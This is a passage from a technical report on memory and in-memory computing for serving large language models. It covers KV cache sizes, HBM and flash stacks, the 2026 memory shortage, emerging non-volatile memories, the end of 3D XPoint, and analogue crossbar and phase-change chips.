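The same effect limits speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. A dense model reads barely more data from memory to check five tokens than to produce one. This mixture-of-experts model would read 3.4 times as much if each token's experts were selected independently, so even if all five predictions were correct, speed would rise by less than half.

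### The key-value cache

The intermediate results in a conversation's KV cache are called keys and values. A transformer needs them for attention, the step in which it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For every earlier token, each layer has a key, a list of numbers that determines how relevant that token is, and a value, a list that contributes to the result. In the standard design, the cache grows with every token by

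2 × layers × attention heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where a head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. ApX, an unofficial source, lists 61 layers and 128 heads of 128 numbers each for the previous model, Mistral Large 3. At one byte per number, that would be 2 megabytes per token. But ApX also lists a compressed cache, in which each layer stores a single list of 512 numbers that stands in for the keys and values of all its heads. This reduces the cache to about 31 kilobytes per token, a sixty-fourth of the size.

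If Large 4 has the same dimensions, one user on the 8-terabyte-per-second system could expect at most these speeds:

| Tokens in context | Standard cache | Speed | Compressed cache | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 GB | 157 per second | 0.03 GB | 163 per second |
| 68,000 | 136 GB | 43 per second | 2.1 GB | 156 per second |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 GB | 4 per second | 31 GB | 100 per second |

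The middle row is the median prompt length for AI agents given earlier, and the last row is the longest context that Large 4 accepts. A context that long would hardly be usable without compression.

Even compressed caches slow generation when there are many users. A thousand agents with 68,000 tokens each need 2,100 GB of cache, twice the size of the weights. Reading both takes 0.4 seconds per step, so each agent gets 2.5 tokens per second. With still more agents, total output approaches a ceiling of about 3,800 tokens per second, because each new agent adds its own cache to the data read at every step. The compressed cache also requires extra arithmetic, but in this example that takes only about 0.1 seconds per step.

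A rack of 72 Rubin chips has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, which could hold the weights and the caches of about 9,000 such agents. The rack can read its entire memory 67 times per second, so each agent would get at most 67 tokens per second, or fewer if the network between the chips adds delays. People speak at around three tokens per second, though a model may need many tokens of reasoning for each token in its answer.

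### Taller stacks and custom base dies

SK Hynix sent customers samples of the next version, HBM4E, in June, according to Chen (2026) in *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers*. Mujtaba (2026), in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*, reports that a 12-layer stack holds 48 GB and transfers 4 terabytes per second. Later generations could have 20 or 24 layers, according to Blocks and Files.

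Industry sources cited in *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips* (Han, 2026) say heat is the main obstacle to high-capacity stacks. Heat from the base die and lower layers has to escape through the layers above, and DRAM leaks charge faster when hot. Power efficiency is improving more slowly than bandwidth. Micron claims its HBM4 has 2.3 times the bandwidth of its HBM3E and over 20% better power efficiency, so a stack at full speed would still draw up to 1.9 times the power. Hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of neighbouring dies directly instead of using solder bumps, would make stacks thinner and let heat through more easily, but its introduction has been delayed.

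Samsung makes its HBM4 base die in a 4-nanometre process meant for processors, which leaves room for circuits beyond simple connections. In custom HBM, a customer can add its own circuits to the base die, such as the memory controller, which otherwise takes up space on the GPU, or circuits that do some arithmetic. Samsung planned to provide samples of custom HBM in 2027. Custom dies could reduce the energy spent on moving data, but only if they also shorten the route on the processor, where Karfakis and colleagues found that an HBM access on the A100 uses most of its energy.

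### High-bandwidth flash

Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, traps charge inside an insulator and keeps it without power. Manufacturers build it with hundreds of layers of cells in one die, so it stores far more per chip than DRAM. High-bandwidth flash would stack flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. Ma and Patterson recommend it as a way to get ten times the capacity of HBM at a similar bandwidth.

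The American flash maker SanDisk announced the technology in 2025, with a target of 512 GB and 1.6 terabytes per second per stack. It planned to deliver samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first AI devices with this memory in early 2027. Three of these stacks could hold all of Mistral Large 4, which would otherwise need 30 HBM4 stacks of 36 GB each.

But three stacks would provide only 4.8 terabytes per second. That is enough for 98 tokens per second with one user, because most experts stay idle and their weights don't have to be read. With a thousand users, the system would have to read nearly all the weights at each step, so each user would get fewer than five tokens per second. High-bandwidth flash would therefore suit large mixture-of-experts models that serve few people at a time.

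Flash also takes microseconds to begin a read, and the chip can't request an expert's weights until the router has selected that expert. A delay of 10 microseconds in each of 61 layers would add a tolerable 0.6 milliseconds to the 10 milliseconds that a token already takes. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, which makes it a poor choice for training or for a constantly changing KV cache.

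### 3D DRAM

HBM adds layers by stacking finished dies. In 3D DRAM, manufacturers would instead build many layers of cells within a single die, as they do with flash. The usual design lays the capacitor on its side, so it can be long without making the cell tall.

DRAM is harder to build in stacked layers than flash because every cell needs a capacitor and a transistor with very low leakage. In 2024 SK Hynix reported a five-layer test device with a yield of 56%. In 2025 the Belgian research centre imec and Ghent University grew 120 pairs of silicon and silicon-germanium layers on a full-size wafer. This is a possible starting material for 3D DRAM, not a working chip. Manufacturers generally expect volume production around 2030 or later. 3D DRAM would raise capacity by fitting more cells on each die, but bandwidth would still depend on the connections to the processor, so it would complement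 HBM.

### Memory pooled over a network

Processors can also share memory elsewhere in the rack or data centre. Compute Express Link (CXL), an industry standard, lets a processor use memory in a separate box almost as if it were its own. A 16-lane PCIe 6 link carries about 128 gigabytes per second in each direction, less than 1% of Rubin's HBM bandwidth. If the active weights of Mistral Large 4 had to cross this link for every token, the model would produce fewer than three tokens per second.

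The link is much more useful for the caches of conversations that have paused. Fetching a compressed cache of 68,000 tokens takes about 17 milliseconds. Processing the prompt again would take at least 0.67 seconds at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 40 times as long. Mistral accordingly charges about a tenth as much for input already in its cache as for new input.

CXL memory is already on sale, though few data centres share large pools of it between servers. NVIDIA's racks can also use the memory attached to their ordinary processors, which is faster. Micron sells modules that give each of the 36 Vera processors in a rack up to 2 terabytes of memory and 1.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

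### The memory shortage of 2026

For most buyers, supply is a more immediate problem than any of these technical limits. NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks per month, according to 박. At 576 stacks per rack, those shipments require more than 576,000 HBM4 stacks per month. HBM also takes wafers away from other products. Micron has estimated that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM.

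In March, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said the supply of wafers was more than 20% below demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. The article also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the combined prices of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise by 130% by the end of 2026, making PCs 17% more expensive.

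In a July interview, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the memory industry's history and that demand would exceed his company's capacity even beyond 2030, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*. At the groundbreaking for a factory in Indiana in August, he said the shortage would last until the end of 2030, according to Eastmoney's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

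New factories will take years to ease the shortage. Samsung expects its next large DRAM plant in 2028, and Micron expects the first output from a new HBM plant in Hiroshima the same year. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix is raising its spending on capacity from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion ($30 billion) in 2026.

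SK Hynix benefits when customers believe that memory will stay scarce, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. In the third quarter its operating profit was about 80% of its revenue. Still, customers have backed the forecast by signing long-term agreements for more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. But by late October its shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. Such a slowdown could end the shortage well before 2030, even without new memory technology.

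## Memory devices that keep data without power

Unlike DRAM and SRAM, flash keeps its data without power, but it is slow to write and, as Wang, Li and Jiang note in *MRAM* (2026), wears out after tens of thousands of write cycles. Five families of newer devices are meant to keep data without power and run at speeds closer to DRAM's. Most store a bit as a high or low resistance, which the chip reads by applying a small voltage and measuring the current. Some can also hold resistances in between, so a single cell could store a whole neural-network weight instead of one bit.

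### Resistive memory

A resistive cell (ReRAM) has a thin insulator, often hafnium oxide or tantalum oxide, between two electrodes. A strong initial voltage drives oxygen out of its normal positions and leaves a chain of gaps, called vacancies, that conducts electricity. A voltage in the opposite direction returns some of the oxygen and breaks the chain, and a further pulse repairs it. A related type uses a chain of metal atoms, as in the silver nanowire junctions. At 0.2 volts, a 10,000-ohm cell passes 20 microamperes and a million-ohm cell passes 0.2 microamperes, so the two states are easy to tell apart.

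To write an analogue value, the chip limits the current so that the chain stops growing at a certain thickness, then measures the resistance and corrects it with smaller pulses. In 2023 a group led by J. Joshua Yang at the University of Southern California distinguished 2,048 levels in one device this way.

The narrowest part of the chain has so few atoms that the same pulse can leave a different resistance each time, and a single atom that moves later can make the current jump. After many cycles, a cell may get permanently stuck on or off. *Pr1–x Ca x MnO3‑Based Memristive Heterostructures* covers an alternative in which vacancies change the resistance across the whole contact, which should average out some of the randomness.

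### Phase-change memory

Phase-change memory uses a material, usually an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium, that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. A short, strong current pulse melts a small region, which cools too fast to crystallise and becomes glass. A longer, weaker pulse warms the glass until crystals form again. The chip can set intermediate resistances by crystallising only part of the region. In 2016, IBM used eight resistance levels to store three bits per cell in an array of about 64,000 cells.

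The glass isn't stable, and its resistance R drifts upwards with time t:

R(t) = R(t₀) × (t/t₀)^ν

With a typical exponent ν of 0.05, the resistance rises by 77% between one second and one day after writing. This is harmless in a cell that stores one bit, because it moves the high-resistance state further from the low one. In a cell with intermediate levels, though, it can push one level into the range of the next. Repeated melting separates the elements of the alloy and can open holes in it, until the cell no longer switches.

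### Magnetic memory

A magnetic cell (MRAM) has two magnetic layers with a very thin insulator between them. One layer's magnetisation is fixed and the other's can flip. Electrons tunnel through the insulator more easily when the two point the same way. Wang and colleagues give the usual measure of the difference:

TMR = (R_opposite − R_parallel) / R_parallel

At a tunnel magnetoresistance of 200%, which working arrays have exceeded, the high resistance is only three times the low one. In the main commercial type, spin-transfer torque (STT), a current through the cell writes the bit. The fixed layer aligns the spins of the passing electrons, which then turn the magnetization of the free layer.

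Heat can turn it too. The average time before a cell flips by itself is

τ = τ₀ e^Δ

where τ₀ is about a nanosecond and Δ is the energy barrier divided by the thermal energy. With Δ = 60, a cell keeps its bit for 3.6 billion years on average. A chip with a billion such cells can nevertheless expect its first flip within four years. Since Δ is proportional to the layer's volume, halving the volume reduces it to 30, and a single cell then lasts three hours.

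A higher barrier keeps data longer but requires more current to write. Heat makes the switching time random, so writes occasionally fail, and the write current gradually damages the insulator. Wang and colleagues describe one 32-megabit array that reads in 5.9 nanoseconds but writes only 7.4 megabytes per second, so rewriting all 4 megabytes takes more than half a second. A newer type, spin-orbit torque (SOT), sends the write current through a metal strip beside the cell, which avoids damaging the insulator but makes the cell larger.

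### Ferroelectric memory

In a ferroelectric crystal, a voltage shifts some of the ions slightly up or down, and they stay there after the voltage is turned off. The standard ferroelectric memory (FeRAM) cell is a DRAM cell with such a crystal in its capacitor. To read it, the chip applies a voltage that pushes the ions in one of the two directions and measures the charge that flows. If the ions move, more charge flows, and the chip then has to write the old value back.

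Reading therefore wears the cell, but a cell that survives 10¹² cycles would last about 470 years at 67 reads per second, the rate at which a Rubin chip can read its whole memory. With use, charged defects can hold the ions in place, or the crystal can become easier to switch in one direction than the other. Another design puts the ferroelectric layer into a transistor, where its state changes how easily the transistor conducts. The state can then be read without erasing it, and the cell can store analogue values if only part of the layer switches.

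### Electrochemical memory

An electrochemical cell works like a tiny battery whose charge sets a resistance. It has a channel that carries current, a gate, and an electrolyte between them. A voltage pulse at the gate pushes ions through the electrolyte into the channel, which changes the channel's conductance slightly, and an opposite pulse draws them out. Because many ions spread through the channel, the conductance can change in smaller and more even steps than in a resistive cell, which makes these devices attractive for training. Reading uses a separate path from writing. But ions can leak back, and the cell's three terminals take up more space than the two in a resistive cell.

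The University of Chicago's *Stretchable AI patch computes on your body, no server required* describes a soft version for medical use. Its gel electrolyte tended to flow between neighbouring devices and short-circuit them, so the team developed a gel that hardens under ultraviolet light. The process can produce 10,000 transistors per square centimetre, so storing 100 billion weights at one per transistor would take 1,000 square metres. According to Tech Times' *Stretchable Neuromorphic Electronics* (2026), the patch ran a heart-monitoring algorithm in 10 milliseconds, with 99.6% accuracy on cardiac wavefronts.

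### Single devices and whole arrays

The table below combines results from products, test chips and single devices, which are not equivalent. Most of the magnetic figures are from Wang and colleagues. *Magnetoelectric Multiferroics for the Next‐Generation Ultralow‐Power Electronics* gives the magnetic array size and the ferroelectric product figures. The phase-change endurance is for 3D XPoint and comes from Smith (2022), *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business*. The phase-change array size is that of Intel and Micron's first 3D XPoint chips. The figure of eight levels comes from IBM.

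For resistive memory, the write energy is the lowest that *Flexible Neuromorphic Memristors* reports for printed molybdenum disulphide devices. The speed and endurance are from a tantalum oxide cell that Samsung researchers described in 2011, and the levels are from Yang's group. SanDisk and Toshiba presented the 32-gigabit resistive chip in 2013, and Micron presented a 32-gigabit ferroelectric chip in 2023. The speed for electrochemical memory is from proton-based devices built at MIT in 2022. Table cells are empty where there is no comparable figure.

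| | Resistive | Phase-change | Magnetic | Ferroelectric | Electrochemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write energy | Femtojoules (best devices) | | 10 pJ per bit (automotive memory) | | |
| Write speed | 10 ns (single device) | | About 1 ns (64-kilobit SOT array) | | Nanoseconds (single devices) |
| Endurance, cycles | Over 10¹² (single device) | Millions (product) | 10⁶ to over 10¹⁴, by design | About 10¹⁵, including reads (product) | |
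| Retention | | | 10 years or more | 10 years at 85 °C (product) | |
| Levels per cell | 2,048 (single device) | 8 (array) | 2 | 2 (product) | Many (single devices) |
| Array size | 32 gigabits (test chip) | 128 gigabits (product) | 1 gigabit | 16 megabits (product), 32 gigabits (test chip) | 10,000 devices per cm² |
| Status in 2026 | Sold inside microcontrollers | 3D XPoint discontinued, some use in microcontrollers | Sold inside microcontrollers and as separate chips | Sold as small chips | Laboratory |

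The values in the resistive memory column come from different materials, and no single device offers them all. Nobody has shown 2,048 levels or 10¹² cycles in every cell of a 32-gigabit chip. The endurance range for magnetic memory is wide because it covers designs for different uses. Wang and colleagues report that designs meant to replace working memory survive more than 10¹⁴ writes. Versions for microcontrollers are specified for only a million writes but keep their data for over 20 years above 150 °C. The same cell may not offer both that endurance and that retention.

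Many laboratory demonstrations are far smaller than anything in the table. *Brain-like synapse chip computes at 'lightning speed', dissolves in mins* (Uko, 2026) describes a flexible 10-by-10 array of artificial synapses that researchers printed from liquid ink at room temperature. It switches in 26 nanoseconds and dissolves in a six-minute chemical treatment. Even a linear classifier for handwritten digits needs 7,840 weights, and the researchers simulated their digit test. A model with 100 billion weights would need a billion of these 100-device arrays.

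Companies test new materials differently, often in cells where a transistor controls each memristor and both sit inside a normal chip. Springer Nature Research Communities' *The gap between academia and industry in resistive switching research* shows such a cell from a 16-kilobit array made in a 28-nanometre process. The array is also small, but tests on it can show how much the cells differ from each other and whether they survive the rest of the manufacturing process.

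### Why none has replaced DRAM

These memories have the most trouble competing on cost per bit. Chip designers measure cell area in units of F², where F is the size of the smallest feature the process can print. A DRAM cell takes about 6 F², and *Magnetoelectric Multiferroics* puts both ferroelectric and magnetic cells at 6 to 30 F². Even the smallest of these cells would only match DRAM's, and unfamiliar materials and lower yields would add to the cost. A resistive cell can shrink to 4 F², and manufacturers can stack several layers of them. But flash makers already stack hundreds of layers and store several bits in each cell, and according to the review of Pr₁₋ₓCaₓMnO₃ devices, this lead in capacity and cost kept resistive memory out of flash's market.

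The endurance a memory needs depends on its use. If a replacement for Rubin's HBM used half of the chip's bandwidth for writing and spread the writes evenly, it would write to each cell 33 times per second. Each cell would reach a million writes in about eight hours and 5 billion in five years. Commercial ferroelectric memory and the more durable magnetic designs could survive that, but 3D XPoint couldn't. Storing weights for inference requires much less endurance, since replacing them every week for ten years takes only 520 writes.

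Variability is a greater problem in large arrays than in single devices. One faulty bit in a million means 800,000 errors in a 100-gigabyte model, and the extra cells and circuits that correct them add to the cost. Small differences matter more when cells store analogue values. If 16 evenly spaced levels share a cell's range and the written value has a standard deviation of 3% of that range, about a quarter of the cells end up closer to a wrong level. With only two levels, the same spread causes practically no errors. *Emerging Nonvolatile Memory Technologies in the Future of Microelectronics* (Katehi, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists non-uniform materials, noise, and the time and energy of rewriting among the main unsolved problems.

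### 3D XPoint

Intel and Micron got further than anyone else in selling a new memory as a partial replacement for DRAM. In 2015 they announced 3D XPoint, which has phase-change cells where stacked wires cross. They promised it would be 1,000 times as fast as flash and 1,000 times as durable, according to HotHardware's *Micron Ditches 3D XPoint Memory Development*. Micron expected it to cost half as much as DRAM and five times as much as flash, according to TechPowerUp's *Micron Abandons 3D XPoint Memory & Looks to Sell Factory*.

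Intel sold the chips under the name Optane, as solid-state drives and as modules for server memory slots. The modules held more than DRAM modules and kept their data without power, which was useful for large databases. But Smith reports that they cost as much as DRAM and transferred data more slowly, while the drives cost much more than even fast flash drives. Customers who didn't need Optane's combination of features got better value from DRAM or flash.

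The modules were also late. According to EEJournal, they arrived only in early 2019, and Intel's processors supported them two generations later than planned. When Micron withdrew, Blocks and Files quoted the analyst Mark Webb, who thought that far fewer than 10% of servers needed the modules.

Low sales then kept the cost high. A single factory, in Lehi, Utah, made all the 3D XPoint chips, and Intel's orders didn't use its full capacity. AnandTech's *Micron Abandons 3D XPoint Memory Technology* puts Micron's cost for the unused capacity at over $400 million a year. Micron gave up the technology in 2021 and sold the factory to Texas Instruments. Intel gave it up in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of unsold stock. Gwennap, in *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*, estimates that Intel had already lost $7 billion on it.

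Tom's Hardware's *Intel schedules the end of its 200-series Optane memory DIMMs* reports that shipments of that series were due to end in late 2025 and that neither company still made the chips. The present DRAM shortage would make a cheaper substitute attractive, but a new supplier would need to build a factory and expect DRAM prices to stay high long enough to pay for it. High-bandwidth flash is aimed at a similar gap in the market, and its makers have the advantage of already producing flash cells in enormous numbers.

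### Where these memories sell

The main market for these devices is in microcontrollers, small chips that combine a processor with its memory and control things like car parts, machines and payment cards. Microcontrollers need only a few megabytes of memory that keeps data without power, so cost per bit matters less than the cost of adding the memory to the chip. For decades they used embedded flash. Katehi and colleagues report that charge leakage stopped embedded flash from shrinking at about 28 nanometres. According to Wang and colleagues, it also requires high voltages and six or seven extra lithography masks, compared with three for magnetic memory. Manufacturers can add magnetic and resistive cells among the wiring above the transistors, so the transistors need little change.

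SemiWiki describes cars as the main market for these memories in 2025, with growing use in security chips and industrial microcontrollers. Resistive memory was becoming more common in several high-volume products, while magnetic and phase-change memory suited products that needed speed or endurance. Aircraft and spacecraft makers also buy magnetic memory because radiation can disturb stored charge but rarely flips a magnetic layer.

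TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) lists TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and UMC among the suppliers of commercial magnetic or resistive memory, mostly made with 20-nanometre-class processes. TSMC and NXP have since introduced automotive chips with magnetic memory at 16 nanometres, and the roadmap extends to 8 and 5 nanometres. Infineon and Weebit Nano also offer resistive memory for small devices outside data centres.

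A finer manufacturing process alone doesn't give these memories nearly enough capacity for a language model. The 32-megabit magnetic array described above, which was designed for high-end microcontrollers, holds 4 million 8-bit weights, so storing 100 billion weights would take 25,000 arrays. *Technology Roadmap of Bioinspired Computing Hardware* (2026), written by 73 researchers from 49 institutions according to PolyU (2026), considers not only storage but also hardware that borrows the brain's parallelism and adaptability. It argues that progress depends on materials scientists, device physicists, neuroscientists and computer scientists working together. For AI, the commercial case for these memories may therefore depend less on replacing DRAM than on whether a cell that both stores a weight and multiplies by it is worth a higher price per bit.

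## Computing inside the memory array

When a chip reads a resistive cell, the current through the cell equals the applied voltage multiplied by the cell's conductance. In-memory computing uses this multiplication to do a neural network's arithmetic where the weights are stored. Analogue designs calculate with currents and charges, while digital designs put ordinary logic circuits in or right next to the memory array.

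### How a crossbar multiplies

In a crossbar array, the chip stores each weight as the conductance G of the cell where a row wire crosses a column wire, applies the inputs to the rows as voltages V, and measures the current that leaves each column. For column j this current is

I_j = Σ G_ij·V_i

where the sum runs over all rows i. Ohm's law gives the products, and because currents that meet in a wire add up, the column gives their sum. Suppose a layer has to compute this:

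```
[  3   1 ]   [ 2 ]   [   3×2  + 1×3 ]   [ 9 ]
[ -2   4 ] × [ 3 ] = [ (-2)×2 + 4×3 ] = [ 8 ]
```

If one unit of weight is 10 microsiemens (µS), the conductance of a 100,000-ohm resistor, and one unit of input is 0.1 volts, then a current of 1 microampere (µA) represents the number 1. A conductance can't be negative, so the chip stores each weight in two cells on separate columns and subtracts one column's current from the other's. *Noisy Machines* (2020) describes this standard arrangement.

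| Column | Row 1, at 0.2 V | Row 2, at 0.3 V | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, plus | 30 µS | 10 µS | 9 µA |
| Output 1, minus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2, plus | 0 | 40 µS | 12 µA |
| Output 2, minus | 20 µS | 0 | 4 µA |

The differences are 9 and 8, as they should be. Real cells always conduct a little, but a leak that is equal in both cells of a pair cancels out in the subtraction.

Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, contrast the crossbar's single step with the roughly N² operations that a digital processor needs for an N-by-N matrix. They also list what goes wrong, and sum up the errors in one formula:

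measured current = (G + δG)(V + δV) + δI

Here δG covers errors in the cells and wires, δV errors in the input voltages, and δI errors in reading the output.

### Converters and precision

The rest of the system is digital, so each row needs a digital-to-analogue converter and each column an analogue-to-digital one. The output converters are the bigger problem. If 256 8-bit inputs are multiplied by 4-bit weights and added up, the exact sum can take almost a million values, which requires 20 bits. A typical converter on such a chip has about 8 bits and can distinguish only 256 values. Each additional bit doubles the number of levels and at least roughly doubles the converter's energy use.

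A longer column spreads the energy of each conversion over more weights. If a conversion takes 2.5 pJ, each weight accounts for about 0.01 pJ in a column of 256 cells and 0.04 pJ in a column of 64.

Designers use bit slicing to get more precision out of imprecise parts. The chip splits each number into slices of a few bits, multiplies the slices separately, then shifts and adds the results digitally. With one-bit slices, a column of 256 cells produces sums from 0 to 256, all but one of which an 8-bit converter can represent. But 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights then take 32 conversions per output instead of one.

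Slicing can also magnify noise, because an error in the most significant slice changes the result far more than the same error in the least significant one. Mannocci and colleagues calculate that combining 16 one-bit slices can multiply an error by 65,535, while combining two 8-bit slices multiplies it by less than 300. This does no harm if the noise is small enough for the converter to round every partial sum to the correct whole number.

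Another method replaces each number with its remainders after division by several small numbers. With 6 and 5 as the divisors, 4 becomes (4, 4) and 7 becomes (1, 2). Multiplying the matching remainders gives (4, 8), which becomes (4, 3) because 8 divided by 5 leaves 3. The only whole number from 0 to 29 with those remainders is 28, the correct product. The arrays only have to handle small numbers this way, but digital circuits have to convert everything into remainders and back.

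All these methods use extra time, area or energy to gain precision, and theory suggests that no design can entirely avoid this. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, point out that a device storing exact real numbers could in principle outdo any digital computer, but that the advantage disappears once the result must withstand small disturbances. They cite a proof that the memory a digital machine needs corresponds to the precision an analogue one must maintain.

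### Drift and wire resistance

Drift in phase-change cells directly changes the result of a multiplication. If every cell's resistance rose by the 77% in the earlier example, the chip could correct for this by multiplying its outputs by 1.77. But if some cells have a drift exponent of 0.04 and others 0.06, instead of 0.05, the same correction leaves the first group's weights about 12% too large and the second group's about 11% too small.

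Wire resistance causes an error that depends on a cell's position in the column. If each cell passes 2 µA at 0.2 volts and each segment of wire between neighbouring cells has a resistance of 1 ohm, the cell farthest from the output loses about 2% of its voltage in a column of 64 cells and up to a third in a column of 256. The loss grows with the square of the column's length because the current from every cell adds up along the wire towards the output.

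Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2019), in *Matrix Mapping on Crossbar Memory Arrays with Resistive Interconnects*, compensate for voltage lost to wire resistance by simulating the voltage at every crossing and raising the stored conductances to match. Each matrix needs its own calculation, and a cell already at its maximum conductance can't be raised further. Designers therefore also keep arrays small, so fewer weights share each analog-to-digital conversion.

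### The cost of a whole system

The multiplication takes a single step only if the matrix fits in one array. A matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights needs 1,600 arrays of 256 by 256. Each of the 10,000 outputs is the sum of 40 partial results, so the system makes about 400,000 analog-to-digital conversions and adds the results digitally. Doubling the matrix's width and height quadruples the number of cells, arrays and conversions. The multiplication can still be fast because the arrays work simultaneously, but its energy and chip area grow with N², as on a digital processor.

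Batching doesn't help a crossbar the way it helps a GPU, because the chip has to apply each token's voltages in turn. Pipelining helps, since the first layer can process one token while the second layer processes the token before it. But a single user's output can't fill the pipeline when each new token depends on the last.

The system still has to do everything that isn't a multiplication by weights. Such work took 39% of the runtime in the BERT layer that Ivanov and colleagues measured, so that layer would have run only 2.6 times as fast even if the matrix multiplications had taken no time.

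### IBM's phase-change chips

IBM has built some of the largest analogue chips for neural networks. Its Hermes Project Chip, described in 2023, has 64 arrays of 256 by 256 weights and uses a 14-nanometre process. Four phase-change devices store each weight, and inputs and outputs have 8 bits. An image classifier on the chip reached 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which is close to its accuracy in software.

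IBM reported 2.48 × 10¹² operations per second per watt in a precise mode and 9.76 × 10¹² in a faster, noisier one. Converted to energy per weight, with two operations for each, the figures compare with conventional hardware like this:

| Hardware | Energy to use one weight for one token |
|---|---|
| Hermes, precise mode | 0.81 pJ |
| Hermes, fast mode | 0.20 pJ |
| Reference accelerator at peak speed, with large batches | 0.26 pJ |
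| A100, fetching an 8-bit weight from HBM for one token | 105 pJ |

For a single user, the analogue chip uses at least 100 times less energy than the A100 uses to fetch the weight. The advantage nearly disappears or reverses when the chip is compared with a modern accelerator that serves large batches. This comparison is partly unfair to IBM, whose chip uses a much older manufacturing process than Rubin. But IBM's figures are for one chip at full speed and leave out communication between chips, which a large model would need a lot of.

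The chip holds 4.2 million weights, so a model with 100 billion would need about 24,000 chips. Using fewer chips and rewriting them for every token would bring back the data movement that the design is meant to avoid, and it would wear out the cells. At 192 tokens per second, a phase-change cell that survives a million writes would last about an hour and a half. Mixture-of-experts models would also make poor use of the hardware, because an in-memory system needs cells for every weight but each token uses only some of them. Mistral Large 4 uses less than 5% of its weights for each token.

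A second IBM chip, also from 2023, has 35 million phase-change devices. A speech-recognition network with 45 million weights, stored across five of these chips, made slightly more errors than the software version.

### Language models that tolerate noise

Researchers usually deal with analogue errors by adding random noise to the weights during training, so that the network learns to give the right answer despite the errors. *Noisy Machines* combines this with distillation, in which the noisy network learns to imitate the outputs of a noise-free one. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (Spoon, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) simulated BERT on phase-change memory. With noise-aware training, the simulated network came close to its normal accuracy on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. In the simulated design, digital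 circuits computed attention, using as few as 6 bits per number.

BERT was small enough to retrain, but companies train today's language models on trillions of tokens, and repeating that for a particular chip would be far too expensive. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, developed a way to adapt a finished model instead. They tested it with simulated analogue noise on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Under this noise, the adapted models performed about as well as noise-free versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the numbers passed between layers).

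This result is encouraging because many people already use 4-bit models. But the baseline is a compressed model, so the study doesn't show that analogue hardware can match the full-precision original. Phi-3-mini would also fill about 900 Hermes chips. With extra computation per question, the adapted models improved more than the 4-bit ones, so more inference could recover part of the lost accuracy.

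Noise can also be useful. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) describes running trained models on the Hermes chip and presents noise as a defence against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network.

Ordinary language models are more sensitive to errors because once they produce a wrong token, all later tokens depend on it. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, therefore tried diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and fill it in over several rounds. Using a cluster of 16 analogue flash chips for part of the computation, they found that these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights as ordinary ones. The more likely explanation is that the model commits to each token later, when it has more context. Their tests ruled out their earlier suspicion that the noise might average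 out over the rounds.

However, a diffusion model processes many tokens in each round, so a GPU can also use each fetched weight many times. The models best suited to noisy analogue hardware may therefore gain the least from it.

### Attention in gain cells

Phase-change and flash cells suit fixed weights but not the constantly changing KV cache. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes an array of gain cells designed for this cache. A gain cell stores charge in a capacitor, as DRAM does, but has a separate transistor for reading. The capacitor's voltage controls the current through that transistor, so the chip can read many cells at once without disturbing their charge.

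One array holds the keys and another the values. The chip sends the new token's query into the first array as pulses whose lengths encode the numbers. The resulting currents charge small circuits, which send new pulses straight into the second array. Only the final result becomes digital, when a counter measures the length of the output pulses, so the design avoids conventional output converters. It also replaces softmax, the usual step for turning attention scores into proportions, because softmax needs a sum over all tokens.

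The team simulated the chip's circuits, drew up a layout, and ran a version of GPT-2 in software with the hardware's limitations included, but did not build the chip. Inputs had 4 bits, stored keys and values had 3, and outputs had 5. Each array measured 64 by 64 cells to limit losses in the wires, and 16 pairs of arrays together covered the last 1,024 tokens. Older tokens dropped out of the cache.

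GPT-2's weights didn't work on this design without adaptation. In the 2024 preprint, Leroux and colleagues describe an algorithm that rescales the signals in each layer until their average and spread match those of a version with ideal multiplication. The algorithm reduced perplexity from 1,757 to 21. A perplexity of 21 is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice between 21 equally likely words. With further training, the adapted model performed about as well as the original GPT-2.

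The published abstract reports up to 100 times lower latency and up to 10,000 times lower energy than GPUs. The article's list of contributions still gives the preprint's energy figure of 100,000 times. Both figures cover only attention, and multiplying by the weights would need other hardware.

Keeping the charge long enough is another difficulty. In ordinary silicon, the simulated cells lose 63% of their voltage in 5 milliseconds, about the time the reference accelerator needs to produce one token from a model with 100 billion weights. The cells would need constant refreshing unless the rest of the system became much faster. Cells with oxide transistors can hold their charge for several seconds, and they would need to hold it for 5.3 seconds to cover a window of 1,024 tokens at 192 tokens per second.

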